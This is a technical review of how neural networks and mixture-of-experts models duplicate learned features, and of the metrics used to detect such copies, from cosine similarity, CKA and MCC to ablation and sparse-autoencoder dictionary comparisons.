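Park's hypothesis began with an observation about shared layers. He reasoned that if experts have trouble learning common features, a model should get worse when its experts have to share more of their layers. He cites results for SEED, a method for learning a sequence of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. *Divide and not forget* (Rypeść, Cygert and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEED, which has several experts, five in the main experiments. For each new task, SEED trains only the expert that already separates the new classes best, but all experts contribute to the predictions.

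The test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With the classes divided into 20 tasks, accuracy fell from 86.8 percent in the standard version to 86.7 with one shared layer, 85.6 with 11 and 82.4 with 21. With 50 tasks, it fell from 91.2 percent in the standard version to 88.1 with 21 shared layers. In both cases, sharing 21 layers raised the number of errors by about a third.

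Two aspects of SEED's design could also explain this drop. The method freezes the shared layers after the first task, so that training one expert doesn't disturb the others. With 100 classes split into 20 tasks, the first task contains only five classes, so the experts with 21 shared layers had to build on features learned for telling those five apart. Sharing also reduced the model from 3.2 million to 2.7 million parameters. Rypeść and colleagues treat the number of shared layers as a trade-off between accuracy and size.

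Park also reports results for deep mutual learning, in which two networks train side by side and each learns partly from the other's predictions. On CIFAR-100, the two networks together reached 72.65 percent accuracy. When they shared every layer except the last, they reached 72.06 percent, and a single network reached 69.06 percent. Sharing lowered accuracy by 0.59 points but preserved most of the advantage over one network. The small loss might mean that common features are hard to learn. It might also mean that two separately learned versions of a feature are better than one, because combining predictions works best when the networks make different mistakes.

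Park then tested a remedy, using an existing method that adds small experts to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. He trained the model, which had 55 experts, on 11 image data sets in turn, for 1,000 steps each. Every 100 steps, his algorithm averaged the weights of the two experts that the router had chosen most often and replaced the least-chosen expert with the result. If the two popular experts had learned the same feature differently, their average might develop into a more general version of it, which the router could then choose.

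The gains were small. Transfer accuracy, measured on data sets the model hasn't yet trained on, rose from 68.4 to 68.6 percent, and average accuracy over the whole sequence rose from 76.6 to 76.9 percent. Accuracy at the end of training stayed at 85.0 percent. Almost two thirds of the gain in transfer accuracy came from one data set of flower photographs, and seven of the ten data sets used to measure transfer showed no change.

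Park ran the experiment with only one random seed because he lacked the computing power for more, and he acknowledges that the improvement may be due to chance. He also reports that the modified method needed to freeze fewer experts during training, which he takes as a sign that it made better use of what earlier experts had learned. This is indirect evidence at best, since the experiment did not measure whether any two experts encoded the same feature.

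Better accuracy would not have proved that the merged experts had learned the same features, because the algorithm selects experts by how often the router uses them, and two frequently used experts may have nothing in common. Averaging can also fail when two experts do contain the same feature. If one expert detects dogs with its third neuron and the other with its seventh, averaging the weights mixes each dog detector with an unrelated neuron. Other merging methods try to align the neurons first.

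A more direct test would vary the difference between appearances and the skew separately, and look for copies in the experts. Park suggests dividing a large data set such as ImageNet into tasks whose labels vary in similarity. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) offers another design that could be used. It creates a "cloned" language by giving a model a second copy of its vocabulary, so each sentence can appear in either vocabulary with the same grammar and meaning. If an engineer trained a mixture of experts on such data, any difference between two versions of a feature would have to come from the form of the words or from how often each form occurred.

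### Duplication without skewed data

Networks can learn the same function twice even when the data are balanced. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two pairs had separate input and output neurons but came from the same distribution, so a network could have learned addition once and used the same weights for both.

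To find out which weights a trained network used for each sum, Csordás and colleagues froze the network and trained a mask that kept or removed each weight. They trained the mask to get one of the sums right with as few weights as possible. They then reversed the mask for a + b, which removed the weights needed for that sum and kept the rest. In a feedforward network, accuracy dropped to 20 percent on a + b but was still 94 percent on c + d. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, the figures were 2 percent and 100 percent. The networks had evidently learned addition separately for each sum.

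The forms in this experiment did differ, because the numbers arrived at different neurons. Inputs that share no neurons are at right angles, which corresponds to a = 1 in the toy model. But with balanced data, the toy model predicts a single direction at any value of a. This prediction fails here partly because the model allows only one direction per learner, and partly because adding numbers takes more than detecting a feature. To reuse its adder, a network has to bring the numbers c and d to the same place as the numbers a and b, and then send the result to a different output.

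Csordás and colleagues suggest that this routing is the main obstacle. In a standard network, the same weights both move and transform information, so two inputs that take different paths tend to end up in different formats, and a single adder could not process both. Another task supports this explanation. When a network had to add or multiply numbers that arrived at the same neurons, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in between. Across the two experiments, sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operations were the same.

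This also helps to reconcile the result with the race toward shared pathways. The networks of Saxe and colleagues had gates that sent each input to the right place from the start, so a shared pathway was available and only had to learn faster than the other pathways. The adding networks had no such gates and would have had to learn the routing before they could benefit from sharing. Learning a second adder was apparently easier.

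Spare capacity also seems to contribute to duplication. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks that used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently each time. They let the network relearn its first layer for every task, so it could have unscrambled the pixels there and reused everything else. Instead, it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. The network did reuse its later layers when the researchers made old weights much more likely to be selected than new ones, which suggests that it could share weights but had no strong tendency to do so by itself.

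In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) attribute duplication to the order in which a network learns things. They compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of a pixel and returns its color, so each neuron's activity across all positions can be displayed as an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. The researchers trained the second by standard gradient descent to reproduce the first network's output.

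The pictures were practically identical, but the networks produced them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and the same neurons produced both halves of the skull. The trained network computed the halves separately and had no visible symmetry until its last layer. When Kumar and colleagues changed single weights, the Picbreeder skull opened its mouth or winked, while the other skull became distorted. They call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network has several mechanisms where one would do, and "entangled" means that these interfere with functions that ought to be independent.

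Kumar and colleagues suggest that the networks' different histories explain the duplication. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they resembled a skull, so later changes built on an existing symmetry. The other network was trained on the finished picture from the start and learned each half separately. Skew is an unlikely cause, because the training data included every pixel from both halves. Kumar and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in language models, which encounter arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Since calculus requires arithmetic before the model has learned it properly, the model may develop a makeshift version just for calculus.

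The evidence that this happens in language models is much weaker than the evidence from the skull. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered 10 every time. They consider this clear evidence that the model used different procedures for objects and animals, but a single procedure could produce the same error if the word "geese" disrupted it. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, though Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its answers alone don't show whether it had merged the procedures or just improved each of them.

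More data could therefore either reduce duplication or increase it. A network trained to draw trillions of skulls instead of one might at some point learn that they are all symmetrical, or it might accumulate more separate mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues are similarly undecided about mixtures of experts. Dividing a model into experts might help keep unrelated functions apart, but it might also force several experts to learn the same principle. They also mention that experts may be so large that the division has little effect.

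## How duplication is measured

Kumar and colleagues did not determine whether experts repeat each other's features. Answering that question requires a way to recognize copies, but every available measure can miss some copies or count features that aren't copies.

### Cosine similarity within one space

For two units in the same activation space, the simplest measure of duplication is the cosine of the angle between their directions, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, applied this measure to the incoming weights of neurons in the same layer. They started with each neuron as its own group and kept merging the two most similar groups as long as the average cosine between them was above a threshold τ. If n neurons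 ended up in m groups, they counted n − m neurons as redundant.

In networks trained on handwritten digits, a single hidden layer of 100 neurons had no pair with a cosine above 0.4, while networks with four such layers had many pairs at about 0.9. The number of redundant neurons depends on τ, which the researcher chooses. The measure also ignores each neuron's bias, a constant added to its weighted sum. Two ReLU neurons with the same weights but different biases, 0 and −3, have a cosine of 1, even though only the first fires when the weighted sum is 2.

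For sparse autoencoders, researchers usually compare decoder vectors. They compute each entry's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbor, sᵢ = max cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all other entries j, and report the share of entries with sᵢ above 0.9. Mudide and colleagues found a share of 5 to 10 percent in their autoencoders with experts and zero in ordinary ones, and estimated from this that duplicates reduce capacity by up to 10 percent. The actual loss should be somewhat smaller, because the share includes the one copy in each group that is worth keeping. With a share of 10 percent, 5 percent of entries are spare if all duplicates come in pairs, and 8.75 percent are spare if they come in groups of eight. The method of Ayinde and colleagues avoids this overcount because it keeps one neuron per group.

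A threshold of 0.9 also misses the duplicates that Park is concerned with, which differ because each learner saw the feature in a different form. In the toy model of day and night detectors, a moderate difference between the forms (a = 0.5) and a 75 percent skew lower the cosine to 0.88. At a 95 percent skew it is 0.66, although a single detector could still replace both. A threshold low enough to accept that pair would also accept pairs that aren't duplicates. In the toy example of absorption, the combined entry and the entry for feature 0 have a cosine of 0.71 but never activate together.

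Averaging sᵢ over all entries avoids the threshold. To compare two experts, Mudide and colleagues matched each entry in one expert to its nearest neighbor in the other and averaged the cosines. This average needs a baseline because the nearest of many candidates will be somewhat similar by chance. Among 1,536 random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space, the nearest to a given entry would have a cosine of about 0.12. Mudide and colleagues used a more realistic baseline, random blocks of the same size from an ordinary autoencoder, which scored about 0.2.

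You can't tell from the average how many entries are copies. If half of an expert's entries have exact copies in the other expert and the rest are at the baseline of 0.2, the average is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if no entry had a copy but each had a loosely related neighbor with a similarity of 0.6. The average also depends on the direction of the comparison. If a small expert's ten entries all recur in an expert with 1,000 entries, the average is 1 from the small expert to the large one, but it may be close to the baseline in the other direction.

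### One-to-one matching

Nearest-neighbor matching also misses differences in how often each dictionary repeats a feature. Suppose one dictionary has three entries for "dog" and one for "cat", while another has one for "dog" and three for "cat". Every entry has a perfect nearest neighbor in the other dictionary. But if each entry can have only one partner, we can match one pair of dog entries and one pair of cat entries, and the first dictionary's other two dog entries have to pair with cat entries. If the dog and cat directions are perpendicular, the average cosine over the four pairs is 0.5.

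Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a score of this kind for checking whether autoencoders trained on the same activations learn the same features from different random starts. For dictionaries A and B, the score is

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|,

where n is the size of the smaller dictionary, the sum runs over n matched pairs, and the maximum is over all possible one-to-one matchings. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying every one. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, although the formula uses cosines.

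Taking the absolute value of the cosine treats opposite directions as identical. This is reasonable if the sign of a direction is arbitrary, but it can be misleading when activations cannot be negative. In the simplest example of superposition, h = f₁ − f₂, two different features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, so their absolute cosine is 1.

Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 entries on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The type that keeps only the k highest scores reached an MCC of 0.80 between runs. They chose the settings that gave the highest MCC, so this is close to a best case. Barez and colleagues report that, across the literature, often fewer than half of the features stay the same between random starts.

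The average cosine between matched entries also varied widely with how often features activated. It was 0.51 for the rarest features, which activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent. About 17 percent of all matched pairs had a cosine below 0.58. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each entry and rate the similarity of matched entries' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 scored 4.1. The geometric and semantic criteria therefore agreed fairly well, though each average came from only 20 pairs.

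Autoencoders from separate runs can score low against each other even when both have found the network's features. Song and colleagues showed this with synthetic data whose true features they knew. Dictionaries with 160 entries for 80 features scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. They attribute the gap to the spare entries, since several entries can match one feature well and each run may learn a different set. The spare entries don't lower the score against the true features because it uses only the best 80 of the 160.

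Both scores fell when the dictionary had too few entries. A dictionary with 80 entries for 800 features scored 0.75 against the true features and 0.60 against another run. With 16 entries for 16 features, the top-k autoencoder recovered the features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard type. Song and colleagues also prove that under ideal conditions two dictionaries must agree except for the order and scale of their entries. These conditions include perfect reconstruction, sufficiently varied data, and a dictionary in which no two combinations of k entries produce the same activations. Exact duplicates break the last condition, because swapping one copy for the other changes the combination but not the activations.

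### Comparing separately trained networks

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer share a coordinate system, but separately trained networks usually don't. Suppose the dog neuron in each of two networks reads from a fur neuron and an ear neuron, with a weight of 2 on fur and 1 on ear. If the fur neuron comes first in one network and the ear neuron comes first in the other, the dog neurons' weights are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their cosine similarity is only 0.8, even though the two neurons do the same thing. Two neurons with identical weights may also read from different features. The first layer is an exception because its weights apply directly to pixels, which both networks receive in the same order.

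Activations avoid this problem if both networks process the same inputs. The correlation between two neurons a and b is cov(a, b) / (σₐσ_b), where cov(a, b) measures how much their activations vary together and σₐ and σ_b are the standard deviations of those activations. The correlation is 1 if one neuron's activation is always a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant.

Correlation can miss duplication when two detectors respond to different appearances of the same feature. Suppose 10 percent of photographs show a dog, half of them by day and half by night, and one detector fires only on the daytime dogs and the other only on the nighttime dogs. Even if both detectors run on every photograph, their correlation is about −0.05, because they never fire together. If each also responds weakly to the other's dogs, the correlation rises.

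Correlation between single neurons also misses features that another network encodes along different directions. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, one in neuron a₁ and the other in a₂. Network B has the same features rotated by 45 degrees, so b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2. Every neuron in A then has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every neuron in B, and a search for matching neurons finds no copies. But B contains both features, because (b₁ − b₂)/√2 equals a₁ and (b₁ + b₂)/√2 equals a₂.

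Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, compares all the neurons at once. Let X and Y be the two networks' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The matrix XᵀY contains the covariance of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, apart from a factor for the number of inputs, which cancels out.

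In the rotation example, let both features have variance 1. Each of the four entries of XᵀY is 0.71 or −0.71, and their squares add up to 2. Both XᵀX and YᵀY have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a length of √2. Linear CKA is therefore 2 / (√2 × √2) = 1. Any rotation or overall rescaling of B would give the same result.

A high CKA doesn't identify which features two networks share, and CKA can be low even when the networks contain exact copies of some features. Suppose each network has a dog neuron with a variance of 1 and a private neuron with a variance of 9. The dog neurons are identical, and all other pairs of neurons are uncorrelated. Then ‖XᵀY‖² is 1, while ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √(1 + 81), so CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01. Half the neurons in each network have exact copies in the other, but the score is low because the private neurons have more variance. Correlating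 individual neurons across the networks would find the copies.

### A redundancy score for a whole set of experts

For a model with hundreds of experts, we may want a single number instead of a similarity for each pair. Hua, Hong and colleagues (2026), who propose sharing experts between layers in *Meta Expert*, needed a score they could compare across models with different numbers of layers and experts. They rejected thresholds because they wanted a continuous measure. A threshold of 0.9 separates similarities of 0.89 and 0.91 but treats 0.91 and 1 alike. They rejected raw cosine similarity because it falls toward zero in high dimensions, even when experts' outputs have a related structure.

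The method first runs every expert on the same tokens, regardless of which experts the router would choose for them. For expert i, the matrix Yᵢ has a row for each token and a column for each output coordinate, with each column's average subtracted. The product Cᵢ = YᵢᵀYᵢ records how each pair of output coordinates varies together. The similarity Kᵢⱼ of two experts is the cosine between Cᵢ and Cⱼ, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.

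The formula Hua and colleagues give for K is not linear CKA, though they describe it as exactly that. Linear CKA is the cosine between YᵢYᵢᵀ and YⱼYⱼᵀ, which compare tokens with tokens, whereas the matrices in their formula compare output coordinates with output coordinates. Suppose two experts write the same vector, one only on the first of four tokens and the other only on the second. Their formula gives a similarity of 1, while linear CKA gives 0.11. Their formula therefore measures whether experts write along the same directions, even if they respond to different tokens. Unlike linear CKA, it can also change when one expert's output is rotated. If the code follows the printed formula, a high score is weaker evidence of duplicated features than a high linear CKA score would be.

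The next step turns the table of similarities into one score. With E experts, K is an E × E matrix with ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_E measure how much of the total similarity lies along each of E independent directions, and they always add up to E. If all the experts are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1. If all are identical, one eigenvalue is E and the rest are 0. Hua and colleagues measure this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

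ρ = Σ |λᵢ − λⱼ| / (2E Σ λᵢ).

Suppose the experts form k equal groups of exact copies, with no similarity between groups. Then k eigenvalues are E/k and the other E − k are 0. The numerator sums over all ordered pairs of eigenvalues. Of these pairs, 2k(E − k) differ, each by E/k, so the numerator is 2E(E − k). The denominator is 2E², which gives ρ = 1 − k/E. This is the share of experts that could be removed if we kept one from each group.

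Hua and colleagues interpret ρ as the fraction of expert directions that have collapsed into redundant ones. This is exact when the groups are equal but not in general, as the following calculations for four experts show.

| Similarities among four experts | Eigenvalues | ρ | Share of surplus copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One pair of copies, the others unrelated | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
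| Two pairs of copies | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All identical | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Every pair at a similarity of 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |

A set of experts with one pair of exact copies can have the same ρ as a set whose experts are all moderately similar. Since K compares whole experts, ρ can't show whether two of them share a particular feature, such as "dog". It is better suited to comparing models by the overall similarity of their experts than to counting duplicates.

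### Probes and the random-expert control

We can look for a specific feature by training a linear probe on each expert's output. If the probes can detect dogs from the outputs of two experts, both outputs contain information about dogs, even if they represent it in different directions. But neither expert necessarily computed this information. If an earlier layer has already detected the dog, the experts may just pass the result along.

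A probe can recover a feature even from an expert with random weights. Suppose the input is (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the strength of "dog", and an untrained linear expert outputs y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. A probe can recover the dog feature perfectly, because (y₁ + y₂)/3 = x₁. Real experts also contain nonlinear neurons, which lose some information, but a wide layer of random neurons often preserves enough for a probe to work.

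A useful control is a randomly initialized expert of the same size, run on the same inputs. If a probe detects dogs with 95 percent accuracy from each of two trained experts and 94 percent from a random one, this is almost no evidence that the trained experts have dog detectors. If accuracy from the random expert is only 60 percent, training has probably taught both trained experts something about dogs. The probe should read each expert's output before the layer combines it with the other experts' outputs or the layer's input, because those could also contain information about dogs.

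The control is less useful when the feature is already easy to read from the input. A probe may then be almost perfectly accurate on the outputs of both trained and random experts, even if the trained ones have their own dog detectors. Probes also measure only what an output contains. Testing whether later layers use it requires changing the network.

### Removing and swapping units

If two units do the same work, each may make up for the other's removal. We can test this by removing each one separately and then both together. Let Δ be the resulting drop in output or rise in error. The interaction Δ(both) − Δ(a) − Δ(b) is positive if removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Suppose a system reports a dog whenever its day detector or its night detector fires, and both fire on a photograph taken at dusk. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing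 both makes the system miss the dog.

This test detects backup copies but can miss copies that each contribute part of the output. In the earlier example of a neuron divided into two, the separate losses of 1.5 and 3.5 add up to the joint loss of 5, so the interaction is zero.

Swapping one feature for another would identify duplicates. We replace feature b's contribution with a multiple of feature a's, choosing the multiple c that minimizes Σ ‖b(x) − c·a(x)‖² over the test inputs, where a(x) and b(x) are the contributions to the next layer. For the divided neuron, c = 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3, and the output stays the same. Two further checks from Barez and colleagues are whether activating the feature alone produces the expected behavior and whether its effect is specific to the concept. A replacement that restores dog recognition but also makes the model report dogs in photographs of cats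 passes only the first check.

In a mixture of experts, the simplest swap is to send night photographs to the day expert and measure the change in error. This compares whole experts, so the error could rise because the day expert lacks something else the night expert provides, such as a way to recognize streetlights. Retraining after the swap has the opposite problem, because the day expert may learn a new night detector. Swaps between separate networks also need a learned map between their activation spaces, and a powerful enough map could compute the missing feature itself.

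### Copies and differences created by the tool

Barez and colleagues list three possible causes of duplicates within a single autoencoder's dictionary: too little pressure toward sparse activations, imbalanced training data, and training that settles on a poor solution. With imbalanced data, the same dictionary may duplicate common features and omit rare ones. Song and colleagues divided synthetic features into groups that occurred with different frequencies and found that the number of dictionary entries for group i was roughly proportional to pᵢ^1.4, where pᵢ is the group's frequency. By this formula, if there are ten groups of 80 features each, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a dictionary of 80 entries would have about 38 for the most common group and between one and two for the rarest. In a larger dictionary, a common group could receive more entries than it has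 features, which makes duplicates more likely.

A tool can also make one shared feature look like two different ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this in crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Each entry j has a single activation fⱼ(x) for an input x, but separate decoder vectors for the two models. Minder and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version trained for chat. The usual way to find features that only one of them has is to compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

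Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖dⱼ chat‖ − ‖dⱼ base‖) / max(‖dⱼ chat‖, ‖dⱼ base‖)).

A value near 1 means that only the chat model appears to use the entry, a value near 0 means that only the base model does, and a value near 0.5 means that both use it about equally.

The problem comes from the penalty that standard crosscoders use to keep activations sparse, which is the sum over entries of fⱼ(x) × (‖dⱼ base‖ + ‖dⱼ chat‖). Suppose both models encode "dog" along a direction of length 1, and the feature is present at strength 5. One shared entry adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the penalty. A chat-only entry and a base-only entry would add 5 each, for the same total, and would reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss is the same either way. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling, and they found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only entries with a cosine similarity of 1.

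The penalty can also remove a feature from one model's side of the dictionary if the feature is weaker in that model. Suppose an entry is active at strength 1, and its true contribution has length 0.8 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With a penalty weight of 0.8, the best decoder length r for a contribution of length c minimizes (c − r)² + 0.8r, so r = c − 0.4. The chat vector shrinks to length 0.4 and the base vector to zero. Δ rises from 0.75 to 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at half the strength.

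To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues find the scale at which the chat decoder vector best fits each model's activations, then divide the base model's scale by the chat model's. In this example, if no other feature interferes, the scales are 1 and 2, and the ratio of 0.5 recovers the true relationship. They also calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A high ratio in the reconstructed part points to decoupling, because other entries already represent the feature in the base model, while a high ratio in the missed part points to shrinkage.

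By these tests, most of the 3,176 entries that the standard crosscoder classed as chat-only were not specific to the chat model. The problems almost disappeared in a crosscoder that limits the number of active entries instead of penalizing their size. Under such a limit, a shared entry counts as one and a pair of separate entries counts as two, so training favors the shared entry. A standard crosscoder used to compare two experts could list a dog detector that both have as two unrelated features, which would lead an engineer to underestimate how much the experts duplicate each other.

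## Duplication between separately trained networks

Two networks can learn the same features without wasting anything. If one engineer uses the day network and another uses the night network, both networks need a dog detector, and removing it from one wouldn't help the other. The duplication wastes capacity only when the networks share a limited resource, such as the memory of a phone that has to hold both. Suppose the phone has room for 10,000 neurons, each neuron encodes one feature, and two networks of 5,000 neurons have 2,000 features in common. Together they encode 8,000 different features, and the remaining 2,000 neurons encode duplicates.

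Researchers have largely studied the overlap between networks separately from its cost. Most work on overlap compares networks that differ only in their random starting weights, which engineers set with a number called the seed.

### Neurons that recur across networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained four image-recognition networks of the same design on ImageNet, each from a different seed. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 percent. Li and colleagues ran them on the same validation images and compared neurons in the same layer of two networks to find ones whose activations rose and fell together.

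The best pairs matched almost perfectly, but many neurons had no counterpart. In the first convolutional layer, 17 percent of one network's neurons had no match in the other with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37 percent in the second layer, 63 percent in the third and 92 percent in the fourth, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about another's and can pick up relationships that correlation misses. The results were similar, and seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

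A neuron without a match may still encode something that the other network also encodes. If one network uses six neurons for human faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. Li and colleagues tested for such groups by training a linear map to predict each neuron from a few neurons in the other network. This took 4.7 neurons on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that networks learn common subspaces, which are sets of related directions, but divide them among neurons differently. From the third layer on, even a map that could use every neuron predicted poorly. They couldn't tell whether the features there differed or the map had trained badly.

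Matches are much rarer in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one version, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens of text. They then subtracted the correlation they got after randomly rotating the other version's layers, which mixes the neurons together, and averaged the differences. They called a neuron universal if this average was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small.

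Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. One activated when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical texts. A neuron with a close match in one version usually had one in all the others, so these neurons seem to encode features that GPT-2 learns reliably. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appeared early and more than 80 percent were still universal at later stages. Although universal neurons were few, removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

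### Dictionaries that differ between runs

The 1.3 percent figure may reflect the behavior of neurons more than that of features, because many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated features. Comparing sparse autoencoders instead may not solve this problem, since Song and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the entries one to one, first by their encoder vectors, which determine when an entry activates, and then by their decoder vectors. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42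 percent of entries met both conditions. For autoencoders with about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 percent.

Training more autoencoders recovered only some of the missing entries. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the entries in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these entries weren't noise. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly reliably where the entry would activate. Its assigned match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and activated on word fragments.

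All these dictionaries were trained on a single network with fixed weights, so none of the disagreement reflects a difference between networks. If dictionaries from two different networks shared 42 percent of their entries, that would not be evidence that the networks had learned different features. The comparison needs a baseline, obtained by training several dictionaries on each network and measuring how much those from the same network agree.

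In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated where the disagreement comes from. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and 64 active at a time. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if a decoder vector in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the entry's own decoder vector. The average entry reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

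The unstable entries were individually less important. They activated on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. In separate tests, Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable entries and a quarter as many stable ones, to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable entries damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

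Different runs nevertheless placed their unstable entries in much the same region of activation space. Entries can fail to match even when they cover the same space. Suppose three entries in one dictionary point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another point along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets consist of perpendicular directions and cover all three dimensions. But no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so no entries match at a threshold of 0.7.

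Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to make a dictionary unstable, but not that it explains every unstable entry in GPT-2.

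A stable entry, by contrast, is fairly good evidence of something in the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries collapsed, although automatically generated descriptions of the entries could still score well. Researchers comparing two networks could therefore start with the entries that are stable within each network and treat the rest as undecided.

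### Why the shares of matched features vary

The results so far range from about 1 percent to more than 80 percent.

| Study | What it compares | Condition for a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Neurons in two image networks | Correlation above 0.5 | 83% in the first layer, 8% in the fourth |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons in five language models | Average excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.3% in GPT-2 medium, 4.2% in GPT-2 small |
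| Paulo and Belrose | Entries in two dictionaries for one network | Same partner and cosine of at least 0.7 for encoder and decoder | 42% for Pythia-160M, 30% for Llama 3 8B |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Entries in 96 dictionaries for one network | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% in an average run |

Part of the range comes from the studies' different conditions for a match. A neuron with a correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.3 would have a match under Li and colleagues' condition but not under Gurnee and colleagues', because its excess correlation is only 0.4. Neurons that meet either condition may still not be duplicates. At a correlation of 0.5, the best linear prediction of one neuron from the other explains only a quarter of its variance, so one could hardly replace the other.

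How often entries recur also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier studies in which over 90 percent of entries for GPT-2 recurred, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and an older design that penalizes activity instead of fixing the number of active entries. Gerasimov and colleagues found 81 percent of entries stable and almost none unstable with the older design. However, it reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83 percent of their variance compared with 89 percent for the newer design. Longer training helped the newer design only up to a point, and about 8 percent of its entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

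The effect of size depends on what researchers compare. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that wider networks learn more similar representations. But GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries. These results are compatible because two wide layers can hold much the same information but divide it among their neurons differently.

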